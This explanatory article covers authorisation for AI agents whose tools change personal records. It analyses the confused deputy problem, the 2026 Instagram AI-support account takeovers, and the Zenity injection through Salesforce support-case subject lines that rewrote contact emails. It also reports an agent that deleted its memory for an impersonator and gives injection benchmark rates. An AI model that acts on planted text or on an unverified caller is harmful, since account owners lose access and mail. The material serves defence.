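# Least privilege for AI agents that can change personal records

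## How an AI agent changes a personal record

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Companies first used such agents to find and explain information such as a bill or an appointment. Agents in customer support, administration and health services now also have write tools, which change stored data. Least privilege is an old computer security rule that a program should get only the authority its present task needs. Applying it to an agent that edits personal records means deciding what must be true before, for example, a request in a chat window can change the email address on an account.

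### From a sentence to a database row

Take an imaginary utility company whose support agent has a tool for changing contact details. The tool takes three arguments (an argument is one value in a call), and all three are free text:

```
update_contact(customer_id: string, email: string, phone: string)
```

A customer writes that she has switched email providers and gives her new address and her customer number, 40117. The runtime, the software that hosts the agent, sends the model this message, the earlier conversation and a list of tools. Each tool is listed with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the model's system message, so the model receives them as text in its prompt.

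The model then generates a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given values:

```
{ "name": "update_contact",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "40117",
                 "email": "dana.new@example.com",
                 "phone": "555-0142" } }
```

If a tool's schema requires a phone number and the caller never mentioned one, the model still has to fill the field, perhaps with the number from an earlier lookup. *SchemaFill* (2026), a paper on making tool calls faster, explains that the model decides which tool to use, how many calls to make, their order, and every value in them, drawing on the request and the surrounding context. The same tool can appear several times in one response, so the format allows a model to call `update_contact` for five different customers because of one message.

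The record has not changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own"; the company using the agent does that with its own code. The runtime parses the call, finds the function with the matching name and runs it. The function logs in to the database with its own credentials, in this case a single service account (a login that belongs to software rather than to a person) with permission to edit every customer's record. The database makes the change, the runtime passes the result back, and the model writes a confirmation. In OpenAI's five-step description of the exchange, the record changes at step three, before the model receives the result.

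The company's code could therefore run a check between the call and the write. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, describes tools as "model-controlled". An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires the server behind a tool to validate all inputs and implement "proper access controls", and recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations. Each company has to decide for itself which caller may access which record. The utility in the example never did, so its code parses the call and runs it without checking whether the caller may access the record.

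### What every write has to establish

Before a write goes through, the company needs answers to three questions:

1. Is the value well formed?
2. May this caller change this record?
3. Does the record owner, the person whom the record is about, want the change?

A request to change a record can pass one check and fail another. A daughter who calls on behalf of her elderly father may be asking for something he wants without having the authority to ask for it. A customer who has logged in properly has the authority to change their own address, but the address in the tool call may come from a forwarded email that the agent read while handling the request. An attacker's address will nearly always pass a format check, since the attacker wants mail to arrive there.

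The utility's tool checks only the form of a call, and only loosely. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to their schema, but if the schema requires only a string, "pineapple" passes as an email address. A schema that required a valid email format would reject "pineapple" but still accept an attacker's address. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) makes this point about payments in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. A schema can reject a malformed account number, but it can't determine whether the business agreed to pay a properly typed one. Mellafe Zuvic writes that a runtime that treats correct typing as sufficient has "delegated the authorization decision to an untrusted parser".

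Permission has two parts, authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting that party access to certain information. At the utility, the database authenticates only the service account, whose authorisation covers every customer. The caller has typed a customer number, which indicates which record she means but doesn't prove who she is.

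In the classical definition, whether a change is authorised also depends on the owner's wishes. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of the 1975 paper, defines a change as unauthorised when it happens "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". For a contact detail, that person is most naturally the record owner. Saltzer and Schroeder add two warnings that apply to the support desk. The intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and someone can make an unauthorised change without seeing the information they alter. Masking personal data in the chat therefore does not protect the record from a bad write.

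### Why the model's judgement is not enough

One approach is to have the model ask these questions itself and refuse when something looks wrong. The customer-account agent in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a paper on testing agents, follows written rules of this kind. Its prompt tells the model that it changes only the default shipping address, and that it must restate the new address and wait for the requester to confirm it. Asking for confirmation is a sensible way to catch a mistyped street name, but it doesn't stop an impostor, who will confirm their own address.

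The more fundamental problem is that a chat message carries no reliable evidence of who typed it, so even a very capable agent can't verify the sender from the message alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker posed as an agent's owner on Discord, a chat service. The trick failed in the channel where the agent already knew the owner, because the agent checked the user ID that Discord attaches to each account, which the attacker couldn't fake by typing. In a new private channel, the agent relied on display name and conversational tone. It accepted the attacker as its owner and, on his instructions, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and reassigned administrative access.

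Prompt injection is text that leads a model to act against the wishes of the people it works for. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the text arrives in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a web page, and the person in the conversation may be innocent. Mellafe Zuvic describes this attacker as one who controls content but has no access to the code. Controlling the content is enough to attack `update_contact`, because the content determines the arguments.

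Developers can train models to resist such text, which helps, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), doubts that training can ever fully solve the problem. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop it by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation to enforce. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's explanation that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", along with its view that complete mitigation may never come. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, liken this to the way computers have always kept code and data in the same memory, which led to a good share of software vulnerabilities.

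Suppose the model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised changes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to illustrate that security engineers don't want a probabilistic component as the final check, because attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Someone who opens a hundred chats, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers would do better, since they can refine phrasing that nearly worked.

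Human clerks, like AI agents, can make mistakes and talk to strangers, so a well-run helpdesk gives its clerks a procedure and doesn't rely only on their judgment of whether a caller sounds honest.

### A deputy with two masters

The flaw in the utility's design is known as the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and can be led into using that authority for the caller's ends. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, and staff had given it a licence to write there. That directory also held the company's billing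 file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler held the right licence, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

`update_contact` has the same problem as the compiler, with `customer_id` in place of the file name and the service account in place of the licence. Hardy's objections to the obvious fixes also apply. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have had good reason to write there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have had to maintain the list forever. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also observes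 that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the licence. Similarly, a contact-update function may be safe behind an account page that fills in the logged-in customer's own ID, but it stops being safe when the company gives it to an agent and lets the model fill in the ID.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would receive a capability for the user's output file and would never need to handle a file name. OpenAI gives developers similar advice for reliability: "Don't make the model fill arguments you already know." If the company already knows which customer has logged in, `customer_id` should not be a free-text argument.

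The compiler always did what its programmers had written, and its only defect was that it couldn't keep its two authorities apart. The language model in an agent has the same defect, and text can also change the goal it pursues. The NCSC therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

People can fill the deputy's role as well. No AI was involved in July 2020, when hackers reached Twitter's internal tools by making a few phone calls to staff and pretending to be from the company's IT department. The tools let them "take over any Twitter user's account", as New York's financial regulator put it in a report that IT World Canada covered. The victims included cryptocurrency firms and public figures, according to Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*.

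Saltzer and Schroeder set out the relevant principles in their 1975 paper. Under least privilege, every program and user operates with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In any one conversation, the utility's agent needs to edit at most one customer's contact details, but its service account can edit every customer's. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and Saltzer and Schroeder add that this takes a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The utility's database checks every write, but it checks the authority of the service account, so the write passes regardless of who is typing to the agent.

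Removing tools is only part of least privilege. Mellafe Zuvic separates capability gating, which determines what tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether this caller may make this call with these values. An agent that only answers billing questions shouldn't have `update_contact`, and removing it is a coarse but useful form of least privilege. An agent whose job includes changing contact details needs the tool, so each call has to be authorised individually.

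Christodorescu and colleagues point out that least privilege is hard for general-purpose agents, because nobody knows what permissions a task needs until the user describes it, and the next message may change them. An agent asked to comment on one numbered item in a software project needs write access to that item's comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions. Least privilege is easier at a support desk, because the list of tasks is short and the company usually knows which record is involved once it knows who is calling.

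### Why contact fields are different

When a wrong meter reading produces a wrong bill, the customer complains and someone fixes it. Changing the email address or phone number in a record can do more harm, because password resets and one-time login codes are often sent there. An attacker who gets a new email address onto account 40117 can click "forgot password", receive the link, choose a new password and log in. This kind of address change led to the Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026. Any later check that relies on the login will treat the attacker as the owner and allow whatever they request.

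Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the general form of this problem. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a file, they write, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the rules about who has access, who can change those rules, and so on. A recovery email address is one of these rules, even though it looks like ordinary data. A company that treats it like the preferred billing date has, without noticing, given the support agent the power to decide who can get into the account.

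Stored contact details can also influence an agent's later decisions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a security analysis of the personal agent OpenClaw, describes attacks that plant an address or contact in the owner's profile. In one case the attacker registered a web address as a backup location. When a later request called for a backup, the agent still recognised that uploading credentials was sensitive but treated the destination as one the owner had approved. Such entries are hard to catch afterwards because they record preferences, and there is no outside log to check those against.

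*Domijn* (2026), a study of companies that register internet domain names, tried the human version of the attack. Following a script, the researchers phoned helpdesks to reset a password and said that the reset email had never arrived. They then tried to get the password over the phone or have the email sent to their own address. Every attempt failed. Some companies asked for a copy of an identity card, and one required a customer number. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the utility's agent would have accepted the customer number alone.

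As first-line defences, *Domijn* lists calling the phone number on file, writing to the known email address, or posting new login details to the registered address. Each would alert the real account holder to the attempt, but only if the old details are still on file. `update_contact` replaces the email address and the phone number in a single call. If the company sends its warning after that call, using the details now on file, the warning goes to the attacker, and only a posted letter would still reach the owner, some days later.

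## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

In the spring of 2026, Instagram's account recovery failed in much the same way as in the imaginary utility company example. Strangers asked an AI-assisted support tool to reset the passwords on other people's accounts, gave their own email addresses, and received the reset messages. Meta, which owns Instagram, explained the fault in letters to state attorneys general, who receive reports of data breaches in many US states. Reports by journalists and security researchers differ from Meta's explanation on several points, including the cause.

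### What went wrong

Meta rolled out its AI support assistant in March 2026. In its launch post, Meta (2026) said the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, and that it had begun helping people who couldn't log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. These people are hard to help safely because they can't prove who they are by logging in, so the company has to verify their identity some other way.

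Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the fullest description of the fault. The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, helps users who have lost access to their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email them a password reset link, and the system should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", it did not check properly and sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account. The recipient could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

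An intruder who took over an account could read the owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, adds that the intruder may also have accessed connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

### How many accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later.

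In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it counted users without 2FA whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It found 37 in Nebraska and calls that number an upper bound, because some of them may have been the real owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that Meta attached the same caveat to the total of 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* gives that total as a minimum in one paragraph and as an upper bound in another.

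The total is an upper bound only if Meta's criteria are right. They exclude everyone with 2FA, and the count starts on 17 April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If attackers were already using it then, the count leaves out their first victims.

Citing internal Meta documents, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported that the incident affected roughly 34,000 accounts, that hackers breached 20,000 of those, and that more than 3,500 had their usernames taken over and changed. The 20,000 figure matches the Maine listing. The other 14,000 may be accounts where an attacker reset the password but failed to log in, though Isaac and Tan don't explain the gap. Short usernames were worth stealing because they sell for large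 sums.

Press reports also list the dormant Obama White House account among those taken over. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

### Whether two-factor authentication held

The hackers who released a video of the attack said that it failed against every account with two-factor authentication (2FA), according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). They had little reason to understate an exploit they were advertising. On 10 June, Engadget published a correction saying that attackers had aimed password resets at accounts with 2FA but had not taken them over. Two other reports disagreed. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) said that the attack appeared to bypass 2FA in some cases, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked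 high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said that attackers bypassed it entirely.

The confusion may have arisen because, according to Meta's letter, Instagram checked the second factor at login, after the password reset. An owner with 2FA could find that a stranger had changed her password and reasonably conclude that 2FA had failed, even though the stranger never got in.

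That could explain one report by the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong, that someone had changed the password on her main account without her knowledge. It doesn't explain her other claim, relayed on 3 June by Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, that hackers took over a second account of hers despite 2FA. How they got in is unknown, and they may have used another method. This one unexplained case doesn't outweigh the letter, the correction and the hackers' own statement, so 2FA probably did protect accounts from this fault.

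### Whether the address on the account changed

Most press accounts describe an attacker asking the chatbot to attach a new email address to someone else's account. These include the first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and one by Krebs on Security. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (2026) describes a video in which the chatbot emails a code to the new address, the hacker types the code into the chat, and a password-reset button appears. He confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

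Meta's letter says the system sent a reset link to an address that had no connection with the account. It doesn't mention a code or a new address on the account. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says a verification code went to an address that was not on file.

These sources all agree that Meta's system sent a message that could unlock the account to an email address the owner had never registered. They differ on whether the system also stored that address. The video shows what the hacker asked for and what arrived in the mailbox, but not what happened in Meta's database, and the chatbot could have agreed to link the address without linking it. The evidence better supports the version in which the address wasn't stored, because Meta can see its own records and its letter describes only a reset. Some attackers may still have used a route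 that did store the address.

If Meta is right, the attackers didn't need to change a contact field. They supplied an address as an argument to a function that sends mail, and a company that restricted only its write tools would have left that function open. Sending a reset link to an address the caller chooses gives away as much access as changing the address on the account, and it may be harder to notice because the details on file stay correct until the attacker logs in and edits them.

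### When Meta fixed it, and whether the tool is back

The best-supported date for Meta's emergency fix is Sunday 31 May. Meta told Nebraska in a letter that it discovered the exploitation and acted that day. Krebs on Security places the fix "over the weekend", while The Decoder dates it to the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the attacks. Engineers might have patched something that Friday before anyone understood what was happening, but nothing in the letter suggests this.

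What Meta did on 31 May was closer to switching the tool off than to repairing it. According to the letter, Meta:

- disabled the tool, which removed the faulty code path from live use;
- invalidated the outstanding reset links that the faulty path had generated;
- put the potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security check and told their owners to reset their passwords.

In its letter of 5 June, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. The check was therefore still unfixed on that date, although Meta's spokesman Andy Stone had announced on 1 June that the issue was resolved. In its notice to users a week after the letter, Meta said it had fixed the bug.

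The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, wrote that some users reported new hijackings on 2 June. Android Authority reported that members of a Telegram channel claimed Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying interface reachable. If they are right, the letter is wrong about the code path. But no one in these reports confirmed the claim, and people who trade in stolen accounts benefit when buyers believe the method still works. Meta's clean-up, which sent password reset notices to users, may also have caused some of the alarm.

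The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw show that staff agreed "to leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", while every other way into the support system stayed available. This and the claim that Meta disabled the tool can both be true if that experiment was the faulty entry point and the wider assistant kept running. That seems the most likely explanation, and if so, reports that Meta shut down its support chatbot were exaggerated.

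It is unclear whether the recovery tool has returned. The notice of 12 June describes the tool as turned off and the bug as fixed. Meta had made fixing the bug the condition for a relaunch.

### Prompt injection or a broken check

The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection at its core, arguing that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Inside Retail reported that experts told Reuters the attackers had persuaded the chatbot and that such systems remain open to manipulation. Krebs on Security reported that Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the attack to callers talking human support staff into granting access.

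Check Point, a security company, thinks this is the wrong lesson and calls the incident "an authorization story". AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* likewise attributes the vulnerability to the missing barrier between the user and a powerful tool, rather than to the language model. It illustrates this with invented code for a support agent, which extracts a username and an email address from a message and updates the account without checking whether the sender owns the account.

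Meta also says the model was not at fault. The company wrote in its letter that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that internal backend checks had failed and that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

Prompt injection is a poor fit for the attack the documents describe. Injection turns a model against the people it works for, but Meta built this tool to send reset links to people who said they had lost access. The request in the published video contained no hidden command and no instruction to ignore rules. An honest user with a new email address might have typed much the same thing. The only lie was the implied claim that the account and the address belonged to the same person. The model could not have detected that lie from the wording, so even perfect resistance to injected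 instructions would not have led it to refuse the request.

Defining prompt injection as any false statement that a model acts on would be too broad, because it would include lying on a web form. The Decoder also relays a report of a second exploit, in which attackers persuaded the assistant to enter a supposed special mode. That would be prompt injection in the ordinary sense, but the report comes from a single security blog, The CyberSec Guru, and Meta's letter describes nothing like it. The same article calls the main attack a confused deputy attack, which is a much better description, and says that a hard check outside the model should have stopped it.

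The letter mostly supports the accounts from Check Point and AI Village, but AI Village says that nobody had built a check. Meta writes that the system "did not properly verify" the address and promises to fix "the authentication check", which suggests that a check existed but either malfunctioned or didn't cover this route.

Meta's claim that the tool worked as intended is true only if "the tool" means the chat and excludes the check that was supposed to protect it, a distinction that users who lost accounts would be unlikely to make. Meta has not explained how the address got from the conversation to the function that sent the email, or whether the model could see the address on file, so the letter doesn't establish that the model had no part in the failure. Meta also had a commercial reason to defend its agents. Isaac and Tan note that it introduced a customer service agent for other businesses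 in early June. Still, the letter deserves some weight because it is a signed statement to a regulator in which Meta identifies a specific fault and a matching remedy.

Most plausibly, a broken ownership check caused the takeovers and the chatbot made that check easy to reach. AI Village describes an agent in this position as "a very polite way to hit a broken access control bug".

### The comparison that would have stopped it

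Before sending anything, the system needed to compare the address the caller gave with the addresses already on the account. In simplified form (Meta's actual code is not public):

```
if address_given not in addresses_on_file(account):
    refuse the request
```

With this check in place, an attacker could still have triggered unwanted reset emails, but they would have gone to the owner. AI Village warns that such emails can wear an owner down or set up a fake support message.

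The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. Many would, but the Twitter staff who took those phone calls in 2020 show that this isn't guaranteed. A clerk who typed the caller's address into the same faulty system would also have sent the link to the wrong person.

However, the comparison turns away genuine owners who have lost access to the old mailbox. The CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, lists reconnecting a lost email address among the intended jobs of Meta's assistant. Meta says its automated support agents helped raise the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. Owners who can't use their old mailbox need some other proof of identity. Engadget reports that the chatbot seems to have relied on the user's apparent location, which the attackers faked.

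## How attacker-chosen values reach a tool call

The Instagram attackers typed their own email addresses into a support chat. An attacker can also get a value into a tool call without joining the conversation, by putting it in an email or web page that the agent will read, or in a record that the agent will open weeks later. Sometimes the model copies the wrong address or picks the wrong customer without any attacker involved.

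### The caller supplies the value

A man opens a chat with the imaginary utility company, gives customer number 40117 and asks the agent to change the account's email address to his own. The agent calls `update_contact` with the values he typed. As in the Instagram case, nothing in the wording of the request shows that the account isn't his.

A caller can also try to persuade the agent to break its rules. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, against this kind of pressure, using 100 attack scripts across ten common customer service scenarios. A company can run the same scripts against its own model and safeguards.

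Recent models are very good at resisting users who try to override their instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.99% on similar tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's test results and risks. But these scores don't cover the man asking about account 40117, because he isn't trying to override the model's instructions.

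### The agent reads the value somewhere else

Now suppose Dana, the real customer, logs in and writes that her new contact details are in the email she sent last week. The agent searches the support inbox and finds two messages under her name, one from a stranger. It calls `update_contact` with the address from the stranger's message. A check on the caller's identity would pass, because the record is Dana's and she did ask for a change.

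If the company forbade the agent to use any value from outside material, the agent couldn't do what Dana asked. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can't know which file to send until it has searched. The search result may properly supply the file's identifier, because this fills in a detail of a task the user has already authorised. If the same result also contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would exceed the authority the user gave the agent.

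Instructions from outside are sometimes legitimate. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the recipient to enter it on a confirmation page, and the agent has to follow that instruction to log in. A rule that the agent must ignore instructions in outside text would break this login. The rule also wouldn't help in Dana's case if the stranger's message contained only an email address and no instruction.

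### Stored text that a later session reads

Customer records often have free-text fields, such as account notes or the subject line of an old complaint. An attacker can write something in one of these fields in January, and an employee's agent may read it in March. People tend to trust text they find in their company's own database.

Researchers at Zenity, an AI security startup, demonstrated this route at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They targeted Einstein, an AI assistant in Salesforce's software for managing customer records and support requests. Einstein comes without write tools, but a company can add them. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a company that has added a standard tool called Update Customer Contact so that employees can edit contact details by chatting. Companies can also let the public open support cases through a web form or by email, often without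 a login. The researchers used such a form to plant text in the subject lines of several cases.

Salesforce had tried to prevent this. Einstein's model chose which tool to call, but ordinary code put the results straight on the employee's screen without passing them to the model. However, the results also stayed in the conversation, and the model used them when the employee asked a follow-up question. In the demonstration, an employee asked to see the open cases and then asked about the first one. The model treated the planted text as instructions, looked up the company's contacts and called Update Customer Contact on one after another, without giving the employee a chance to stop it. Einstein displayed only the first three cases, so the planted ones could stay off the screen.

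*Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary that the speakers sent out that week, reports that the attack changed every contact's email address, which rerouted customer mail through a server the attacker controlled. The new addresses encoded the original ones, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, so the attacker could tell whom each message was for. The attacker could then read each message and forward it, and the customer might not notice. Zenity Labs' post describes a cruder version that replaces every contact's address with the same one.

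Salesforce and Zenity disagree about whether the attack still works. Salesforce first told the researchers that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but declined to give a date for the fix and closed the ticket. In SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, Zenity counts the flaw among those that vendors had marked "won't fix". In the same article, a Salesforce spokesperson says the company fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, nearly four weeks before the talk. In its undated post, Zenity Labs says the attack still works. Both companies could be right if Zenity wrote the post before the fix.

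The researchers found hundreds of public forms that create cases automatically. Probably fewer companies were exposed, because the attack worked only if the company had also given Einstein a write tool. No real victim appears in these accounts.

By September 2025, researchers at Noma Security had reported a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attacker's text arrived through a public form for sales enquiries and took effect when an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry (*ForcedLeak*, Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). The attack leaked email addresses and changed no records, but the text reached the agent in the same way.

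### Mistakes without an attacker

Dana may ask for an ordinary change and still end up with the wrong address on her account. The model could drop a letter from the new address, use an old address from earlier in the conversation, or open the record of another customer with the same name.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on office tasks such as updating customer records, managing email and scheduling meetings. The share of tasks completed has roughly doubled since 2024. The paper also corrected some of the original test's expected answers. The completion rate doesn't show what happened in the tasks that agents didn't complete. An agent may have stopped to ask which J. Smith the caller meant, which does no damage, or it may have updated the wrong J. Smith's record, locking her out and possibly sending her login codes to another customer.

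A stranger who receives someone else's reset link by accident will usually ignore it, so a single mistake tends to do less harm than a single attack. But the number of mistakes grows with the volume of work. If an agent makes 20,000 contact changes a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, it misdirects 20 customers' messages every month, however well it resists prompt injection.

### Extra calls and altered arguments

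An attacker who influences what the agent reads can try to make it call a tool that the user's request didn't require. For example, a customer asks for a summary of an old complaint, and the agent also changes her email address. Zenity demonstrated this type of attack with an employee who had only asked a question when the agent began to edit records.

The attacker can instead leave the choice of tool alone and change one argument, which Li, Cao and Xiao call within-tool hijacking. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and text from another source gets the agent to pay $100 to someone else. For `update_contact`, the difference might look like this:

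```
Dana's request:   update_contact("40117", "dana.new@example.com", "555-0142")
the agent's call: update_contact("40117", "dana.new@example.net", "555-0142")
```

This is harder to notice than an extra call, because the agent was supposed to call `update_contact` anyway. An employee reviewing the log would see that a customer asked for one contact change and the agent made one. To spot the problem, the employee would have to compare the address in the call with the address Dana meant, which may be in an email that the log doesn't include.

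Dana probably won't notice either, because she expects a message saying her email address has been updated, and she gets one. In an extra-call attack, the agent has to avoid mentioning an action the customer never requested, but here the usual confirmation hides the error. She might catch it if the agent repeats the address it actually wrote and she reads the whole address.

Software that scans incoming text for suspicious instructions may also miss the attack, because an attacker's email address in a message signature looks like ordinary data. Li and colleagues point out that a filter or a check on the tool's name can accept a call to the right tool with the wrong recipient.

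### What AgentDojo scores cover

Researchers still report results on AgentDojo, a test from 2024. It gives an agent working tools in a simulated environment, an ordinary task from a user, and outside material that contains an attacker's text. There are 97 user tasks, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Each trial pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the wrong account. A program then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Measuring both is important because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack but complete no user tasks.

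Li and colleagues found that, with no added defence, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against Qwen3-max and 15.5% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over six styles of attack. VentureBeat reports that Meta measured a similar rate, 17.6%, before applying the protective software it was testing. These figures depend heavily on the attacks used. On AgentLAB, a test in which the harmful step comes only after a series of legitimate ones, attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time against Qwen3-max and 82.1% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B.

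AgentDojo also tests extra calls more than altered arguments. Li and colleagues sorted its pairs of tasks and attacks into 524 where the attack needs a different tool from the task and 85 where it uses the same one, so 14% of the test covers within-tool hijacking. An agent that blocked every extra call but fell for every altered argument would have an attack success rate of about 14%, slightly lower than undefended Llama's. Those 85 pairs matter most to a company whose agent can change contact details and little else, but the company can learn very little about them from the headline score.

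### Cheaper models and flagship models

Support desks handle a lot of conversations, so they have a reason to use low-cost models. In a 2026 test, Mellafe Zuvic compared 12 low-cost models with 15 flagships, the developers' most capable models. The low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action roughly three times as often, at a mean rate of 0.603 against 0.189 for the flagships.

These rates count a trial as a success for the attacker if the model issues an unauthorised call or produces a planted marker. The test environment keeps the call from having any real effect, so the rates don't measure breaches. Whether such a call would change a record depends on the checks between the model and the database.

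Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but some other flagships also had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. The groups also depend on a judgement about which models suit high-volume work, since companies rarely disclose which ones they use.

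The wording of the attack also mattered a great deal. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with a request for the same action presented as part of the user's task. The second wording raised the attempt rate from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7, and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. But with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, it lowered the rate in Spanish from 0.240 to 0.040, though the way the test handled tool calls may have affected that result. All of these runs used one author's set of attacks, delivered in one way and in a single turn.

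*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), another large test, casts doubt on the idea that small models are weak because they are small. It tested 31 models using a collection of 194,331 crowdsourced attacks and found no correlation between size and security, though better reasoning did make models more secure. This result and the earlier one can both hold, because price and size are different. A company choosing a cheap model for its support desk would do better to test that model than to judge its security by its price.

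### Resistance figures for the newest models

The latest system cards report much lower success rates for indirect injection. On OpenAI's test, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so they may do less well against attack methods that weren't in their training.

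Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, which favors its own model, but the test comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

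Buyers can't easily compare developers using the developers' own numbers. VentureBeat notes that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance without giving a figure, and that Meta's published numbers measure its protective software rather than the model alone.

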